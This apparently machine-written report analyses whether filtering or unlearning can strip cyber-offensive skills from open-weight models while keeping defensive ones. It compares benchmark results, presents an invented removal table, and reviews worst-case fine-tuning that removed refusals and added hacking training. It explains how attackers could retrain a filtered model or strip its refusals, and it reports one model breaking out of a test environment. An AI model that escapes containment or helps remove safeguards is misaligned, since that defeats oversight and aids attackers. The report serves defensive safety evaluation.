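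Gray Swan's tests suggest the same thing. Its automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario to get harmful help from Beam. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios in a group of domains that included cyber, compared with fewer than half in biology and chemistry. In the cyber scenarios, an answer counted as a success only if it contained things such as working code or commands and details specific to the target. A model that lacked the knowledge would have failed even if it had complied, so Beam must have had, or been able to work out, a good deal of it.

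In a related effort, Anthropic experimented with reducing the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, more than its other abilities during training. Outsiders can't easily judge the result because the model refuses so many cyber requests, and they don't have the weights they would need to remove the refusals. Releasing the weights of a model trained this way would allow a much more informative test.

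### What defenders and programmers may have lost

Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills, but the comparison it reports covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Defenders need the first skill, but many can do without the second. Suppose each task requires the model to find a flaw and then exploit it, and the unfiltered version succeeds at each step about 95.1% of the time, which gives 90.5% overall. If filtering reduced only the exploitation rate, to about 85%, the overall score would fall to 81%. It would also fall to 81% if both rates dropped to 90%, but then the model would also be worse at finding flaws for defenders. Scoring the steps separately would distinguish the two cases.

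Tencent's exclusions create a risk for defenders. Malware analysts rely on reverse engineering because malware comes without its source code. Hy4 might be good at repairing an organisation's own software but much worse at explaining what an intruder left behind, which was the help Hugging Face needed. Leaving out penetration testing also affects defenders.

Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are weaker at offence and better at defence. This is plausible for Hy4, since Tencent trained it to find and fix flaws. But a newer model may be better at defence because it is more capable overall. Only a comparison with an unfiltered version of the same model on defensive tasks would show how much defensive ability was lost to filtering.

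General coding scores are only partly reassuring. In a blind comparison run by Tencent, 163 experts rated models on 203 engineering tasks, and the August preview of Hy4 averaged 2.99 out of 4, against 2.94 for Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. Such a test shows whether programmers find a model useful. A model that had lost knowledge of how attackers abuse programs might still score well while writing code with more security flaws, and the scores would not reveal those flaws unless the test also checked the code for vulnerabilities.

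Refusals clearly account for some of the help that Beam fails to give legitimate users. In Reflection's own safety tests, Beam answered an average of 81.5% of harmless requests across the types of harm covered, and refused or redirected the rest. Defenders who have the weights can remove the refusals, but the model would still lack any knowledge that filtering kept out of its training.

### Putting the ability back

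In *Deep Ignorance*, the main attraction of filtering was that it made models harder to retrain, which depended on the models starting with very little of the dangerous knowledge. K3.1 Pro starts at 81%, so an attacker would only need to supply the practice that Moonshot left out, rather than teach it security from the beginning.

Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 shows roughly what that practice involves. The attacker would set up sealed test systems, let the model try to break into them and reinforce what worked. Training a model with about 3 trillion parameters would still take a lot of expensive hardware, which most criminals don't have. Getting that hardware is a smaller obstacle for a state or a well-funded company willing to share the result.

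Moonshot is well placed to measure this because it has both versions. It could train K3.1 Pro on security tasks that are not in its benchmark until the model reaches 90.5%, then compare the computing power used with that of the omitted training. If a few hundred practice tasks were enough, the filter would have delayed a capable attacker by days. The company could also repeat the test with ordinary coding tasks to see whether customers might restore the ability by accident.

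The same question matters more for Beam, because Reflection offers it as a base for further training. The licence lets anyone modify the model, and the company has worked with partners to support fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This support is meant for businesses that want to adapt Beam to their own work, but it also makes it easier to add offensive skills.

Attackers may not need to retrain a filtered model if they can give it a manual, a published exploit or a search engine. Irregular's challenges for Beam ran in sealed systems without internet access. That is the right way to test what a model knows or can work out for itself, but it may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who lets it search the web.

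### Why developers are filtering now

Governments and security companies gave developers several reasons to act in 2026. The security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. According to Ding and Anderson, Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute. NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits in joint British and American tests.

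China's Ministry of Commerce added a legal reason in October with draft export controls. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware or altering it automatically, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft refers to attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could face separate limits on deployment abroad. Publishing weights makes a model available in every country, so a company that wants to keep publishing them has an incentive to show that its model is not a tool for cyberattacks.

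The draft rules can't be the whole explanation. The Indian Express reported that the government had proposed them only a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, by which time Moonshot had already trained the model and its comparison version. The company may have expected the rules or been responding to the same attacks that worried the government. Alibaba instead avoided the problem by announcing its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

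Moonshot and Reflection both judge their models against what is already available. Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", which it defines as not materially adding to the threat from comparable open-weight models. Under either standard, a developer may release a more dangerous model once a competitor has released a similarly dangerous one. Filtering then only has to keep a model slightly behind the leaders, which is much easier than making it incapable of attacks.

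Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. That balance depends on what the developer removes. Tencent kept the ability to identify software flaws because defenders need it, while the Chinese draft would restrict exports of tools that help discover them.

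## Deciding which capabilities to remove

Tencent chose to keep Hy4's ability to find software flaws and leave out the ability to exploit them. To make such a choice well, a developer needs to know who depends on each capability and whether a model can lose it without losing others. The table divides cyber knowledge into six capabilities.

| Capability | Defenders who need it | Value to an attacker |
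|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in source code | Programmers, security researchers | Reveals ways into software whose code is public |
| Analysing compiled programs | Malware analysts, buyers of software sold without its source code | Reveals flaws in commercial products and devices |
| Writing patches | Anyone who maintains software | Little direct value |
| Detecting intrusions | Security teams, incident responders | Helps an intruder predict what will raise an alarm |
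| Developing exploits | Penetration testers, teams deciding which flaws to fix first | Turns a known flaw into a way in |
| Running a long attack | Penetration testers who simulate whole break-ins | Turns one way in into control of a network |

Most of the evidence on whether these capabilities can vary separately comes from comparing models. If two models are equally good at one task but differ widely on another, the two skills don't always develop together. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a developer could remove one skill from a model that already has both.

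### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Claude Opus 5 was almost as good as the more restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them in tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Anthropic gave both models fully patched open-source programs and asked them to find a new flaw and exploit it as far as they could. Opus 5 at least crashed the program on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 took full control of only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In a test that started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. The crash rates in the first test may be similar partly because the remaining targets were too hard for either model.

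Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, yet the model wrote exploits in more than half of the Firefox attempts. Leaving out specialised training is therefore not enough to prevent a very capable model from learning to write exploits. This fits Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its ability to attack.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, seems to have a wider gap between programming and exploit development. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The test gives a model a known flaw and awards credit for each stage it completes towards running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%. It reached the final stage on none of the tasks, and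 the US models reached it on an average of 20.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly on this one. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a model trained on those answers would learn a lot about programming and little about exploits. If this is what happened, Kimi K3 would be accidental evidence that filtering training data can limit offensive skill fairly well while preserving general ability. But this is a conjecture, and the scores could have other explanations.

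One possible explanation is that Kimi K3 has the knowledge but makes too many mistakes over a long task. Irregular found that the model did well on short tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption, but produced no confirmed result in open-ended research on real targets. The company attributes the model's remaining gap with closed models more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of basic security knowledge. A full browser exploit takes many steps, so small lapses could explain all 41 failures.

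OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber shows what happens when a developer adds offensive training instead of leaving it out. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to improve specialised skills and partly to reduce refusals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the results were mixed:

| Test | Better model |
|---|---|
| Turning known flaws into working exploits (ExploitGym) | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
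| Finding new flaws and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding flaws and writing them up in a report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Developing browser exploits within 300 turns (ExploitBench) | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on the third test because it sometimes wrote shorter reports, so the result is weak evidence that improving its exploit skills made it worse at finding flaws. The ExploitBench result is more surprising because ExploitBench tests one of the skills OpenAI wanted to improve, though the gap narrowed when both models had 600 turns. Exploit development seems to consist of several skills, some of which can improve while others get worse.

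The change in refusals was much larger. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone comparing models' offensive skills therefore has to check that the weaker model's low score isn't due to refusals.

### Attacking and repairing the same software

Tests that use the same flaw for an attack and a repair give the closest comparison. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested three AI agents on 209 publicly known memory flaws. An agent succeeded as an attacker if it triggered the flaw, which is much easier than building a full exploit, and as a defender if it wrote a patch that stopped the flaw from being triggered.

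| Agent | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

GPT-5.3-Codex made 40 fewer successful attacks than GPT-5.5 but only 3 fewer successful repairs. It attacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 but made 55 more successful repairs. So two agents can be about equal at either skill and still differ widely at the other. Opus 4.7 ran with different software tools, which may explain some of the gap between it and GPT-5.3-Codex, and refusals could have lowered any of the attack scores.

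The type of flaw also matters. Opus 4.7 triggered all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11. A developer who looked only at average scores for triggering and repairing flaws could miss a large loss in the ability to repair one type.

Heldt and colleagues also tested agents in five private software environments, where they could not have looked up published solutions. Kimi K3 averaged 0.52 out of 1 for attacks and 0.13 for repairs, and GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 and 0.32. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower for attacks (0.13) than for repairs (0.23). Attacks and repairs were scored by different rules, so a higher attack score does not by itself mean a model is better at attacking than at repairing. But every model was scored by the same rules, so the rules alone do not explain why Sol's order was reversed. Sol's attack score may be low largely because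 of its refusals.

Kimi K3 was among the stronger attackers in these results, even though it was far behind on the browser tasks that made it look weak at exploits. One benchmark is therefore not enough for a developer to conclude that a model lacks an offensive skill.

Repair scores can also overstate a model's ability to fix vulnerabilities. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in an older repair benchmark, but warns that the model may have memorised the published patches. A patch can also pass by blocking only the attack used to check it. When Heldt and colleagues tried other exploits after an agent had stopped the original one, at least one worked in 92 of 524 cases, some of which involved unfinished repairs. If unlearning made a model's patches more superficial, a test with only one attack could miss the damage.

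Finding the flaw is part of a defender's job too. *BountyBench* (2025) found that agents could exploit and patch flaws well when told about them but struggled to find new ones. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives an agent a whole software project without revealing the flaw, its location, or how many times it occurs. The agent must find and fix every instance without breaking the software, whereas an attacker needs only one. No agent was best across all programming languages or types of weakness.

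### Source code and compiled programs

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine instructions that a computer can run. Working out what those instructions do is called reverse engineering. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested models' ability to do this on 262 compiled programs. These were made from 19 programs that experts wrote for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. Each program came with six tasks, such as decoding an unknown file format or cleaning up after malware.

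A model can evidently be good at finding flaws and very poor at reverse engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six reverse-engineering tasks for 31.5% of the programs that produced a usable result, and Claude Fable 5.1 for 26.9%, although both are strong at security work on source code. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did not complete all six for any program and averaged 0.21 tasks out of six. Yet Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities.

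The gap may not last as models improve. With its safeguards off and no spending limit, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in at least one of four attempts for 99.2% of the programs. A developer who relies on a model's weakness in reverse engineering would need to test every new version.

Anthropic lets anyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, but safeguards block most users from having it search compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic reasons that programmers usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. It applies the same allowance to Fable 5.1.

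This rule governs how the model is used and removes nothing from it. A probe reads Opus 5's activations during each conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anyone running an open-weight model could leave out both checks.

A developer could try to turn Anthropic's rule into a removal by making a model worse at reverse engineering. GLM-5.2's scores suggest that the model might still find flaws in source code, so attackers might still be able to use it against open-source software. Defenders would lose help with malware and with products whose makers don't publish the code. Spence and colleagues cite official US figures showing that such makers account for 46.5% of the vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Removing reverse engineering would hurt many more defenders than Anthropic's rule does, because the rule covers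 only the search for flaws and exempts approved users.

### Detecting intrusions and running long attacks

GLM-5.2 is also the best example of a model that is much better at investigating attacks than at carrying them out. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct a real break-in, and Graphistry rated its investigative skill highly. But it scored 24% on ExploitBench and, like Kimi K3, never managed to run its own code. Refusals probably don't explain this, since the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive tasks. Evidently, a model can help incident responders without having strong exploit skills.

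Long attacks depend less on difficult exploits than one might expect. AISI tests models on a 32-step attack against a simulated network with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts and did about as well as Mythos 5, which is better at developing exploits. Kimi K3 completed it once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Removing a model's ability to write new exploits would therefore still leave poorly maintained networks exposed to attack.

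But Opus 5 does not match Mythos 5 on every long attack. In another set of simulations, which included simulated employees and monitoring by defenders, Opus 5 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5. AISI's network had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it provides little evidence about a model's ability to stay hidden.

### A hypothetical removal table

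A developer can study such questions together by removing one capability at a time from copies of the same model and measuring all the others. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of 250 tasks that a model completes, with approximate 95% error ranges. The second row is the control, in which the developer suppresses random features.

| Capability removed | Finding flaws in source code | Analysing compiled programs | Writing patches | Detecting intrusions | Developing exploits | Running a long attack |
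|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 ± 6 | 50 ± 6 | 75 ± 5 | 80 ± 5 | 60 ± 6 | 40 ± 6 |
| Random features | 68 ± 6 | 48 ± 6 | 73 ± 6 | 78 ± 5 | 58 ± 6 | 38 ± 6 |
| Finding flaws in source code | 20 ± 5 | 36 ± 6 | 45 ± 6 | 75 ± 5 | 26 ± 5 | 24 ± 5 |
| Analysing compiled programs | 65 ± 6 | 12 ± 4 | 71 ± 6 | 62 ± 6 | 44 ± 6 | 34 ± 6 |
| Developing exploits | 64 ± 6 | 42 ± 6 | 69 ± 6 | 77 ± 5 | 15 ± 4 | 18 ± 5 |
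| Running a long attack | 67 ± 6 | 47 ± 6 | 72 ± 6 | 70 ± 6 | 55 ± 6 | 8 ± 3 |

Removing the ability to find flaws damages exploit development much more than the reverse. Compared with the random row, removing flaw-finding lowers the flaw-finding score by 48 points and the exploit score by 32, for a spillover of 32/48, or 0.67. Removing exploit development lowers the exploit score by 43 points and the flaw-finding score by only 4, for a spillover of 0.09. In this invented model, writing an exploit depends on understanding flaws but also on skills that finding flaws doesn't require. The developer should target those additional skills for removal.

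Removing exploit development lowers the patching score from 73 to 69, but the error range for the difference between two such scores is about ±8 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 4-point gain to a 12-point loss. The developer would need about 1,000 tasks to narrow the range to ±4, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones.

A developer comparing risk removed with defence lost can first look for options that are worse in nearly every respect. Removing flaw-finding lowers defensive scores by 28 points in patching and 48 in finding flaws, yet it reduces exploits and long attacks less than removing exploit development does, so it is the worse choice however the developer weighs attack against defence. Removing the analysis of compiled programs is also a poor choice, because it lowers intrusion detection by 16 points and exploits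 by only 14.

The choice between removing exploit development and removing long attacks is harder. The developer has to decide how much each point of offensive ability matters. Let a point on long attacks count w times as much as a point on exploits. The risk removed is then

exploit development removed: 43 + 20w

long attacks removed: 3 + 30w

The two options reduce risk equally when w = 4. Removing exploit development reduces risk more unless the developer thinks a point on long attacks matters more than four times as much. It also lowers intrusion detection by 1 point instead of 8. A developer worried mainly about criminals who use published exploits against neglected networks might still choose a high w.

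The risk implied by a score also depends on whether attackers can retry undetected. If a 15% exploit score means that each attempt has a 15% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. An attacker can make those attempts undetected on a private copy of the target software, and a failed exploit is easy to recognise. Someone attacking a live network risks discovery with each failure, so a low score for long attacks may indicate less risk than an equally low score for exploits.

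Further training could reverse the choice. Suppose that a week of it raises the exploit score from 15% to 54% and the long-attack score from 18% to 35% in the model that lost exploit development. Those scores are 4 and 3 points below the random row. In the model that lost long attacks, the same week raises the long-attack score from 8% to 14% and leaves the exploit score at 55%. The comparison is now 4 + 3w against 3 + 24w, and removing long attacks is better at almost any weight. Defenders who use the model without exploit development as released would have to work with its reduced abilities, while a capable attacker would have recovered nearly all of them.

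Removing a capability could be worthwhile even if attackers can recover it by retraining the model, as long as retraining is slow. If it takes six months, roughly the lag that AISI estimated for open-weight models, attackers may find it easier to wait for another developer's model. Even a small loss for defenders is hard to justify if retraining takes only a week.

### Testing the worst case before release

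A developer can estimate how much capability further training could restore or add by fine-tuning the model for harm, as an attacker would, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company was preparing to release. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

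The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. They then trained the model on 264 hacking-competition challenges, in which it had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code, exploiting a program or solving a similar problem. The model could use security tools and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept harder, professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final tests.

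The cyber training had little effect. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below those of OpenAI's closed model o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

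Removing refusals could not raise the cyber scores, because the original model never refused these tests. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Current models have far fewer of these weaknesses, so the same training might now add much more. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they tested to be well below OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, but a year later OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

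OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. On the study's biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Leaving out half of the material on a subject may therefore do very little to reduce a model's knowledge of it, though cyber knowledge could behave differently.

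Such a test can underestimate what an attacker could achieve. The training challenges included no undiscovered flaws in real software, and the tools were fairly simple. The researchers also compared their fine-tuned model with other open-weight models they had not fine-tuned, which would tend to overstate how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. They warn that successive releases could each add little to what is already available but together reach a dangerous level, so a developer should consider the total risk as well as the increase.

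To test a removal, the developer should apply the same harmful fine-tuning to the reduced model and the original. If both end with the same exploit score, the removal offers no protection against an attacker who can do this fine-tuning.

### The tests a developer would need

All of these tests should use the same model, since capabilities overlap differently in different models. The first three take relatively few resources and help the developer choose what to remove and how. The decision to release should depend mainly on the last three, which measure what people could do with the modified model.

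1. Paired items. The developer tests a probe on several hundred pairs of matched requests, about flaws it hasn't encountered, to see whether a removal method could recognise the offensive ones.

2. Overlap measures. The developer compares activations for each pair of capabilities in the table, using principal angles as well as distances, and includes ordinary programming as a baseline. The results help to predict damage but can't replace a removal experiment.

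3. Interventions. The developer extends the two-way test to all six capabilities. This fills in a table like the invented one and shows which removals are worth attempting in full.

4. Offensive agent tasks. The developer tests exploit development and long attacks separately, with refusals removed and several attempts per task. The tasks should be private, and some should be hard enough that the original model often fails.

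5. Defensive agent tasks. The model has to find flaws without hints, write patches that withstand new attacks, explain compiled malware and trace an intrusion through logs. The developer should check the results independently. In Heldt and colleagues' private tests, 9 of 12 repairs that agents described as complete did not earn full marks. Harmless requests of the kind Campbell and colleagues studied would show whether the model has merely become more likely to refuse.

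6. Relearning. The developer compares how the original and reduced models respond to harmful fine-tuning, then repeats the comparison with ordinary programming tasks. A further test gives the reduced model a search engine and published exploits instead of extra training.
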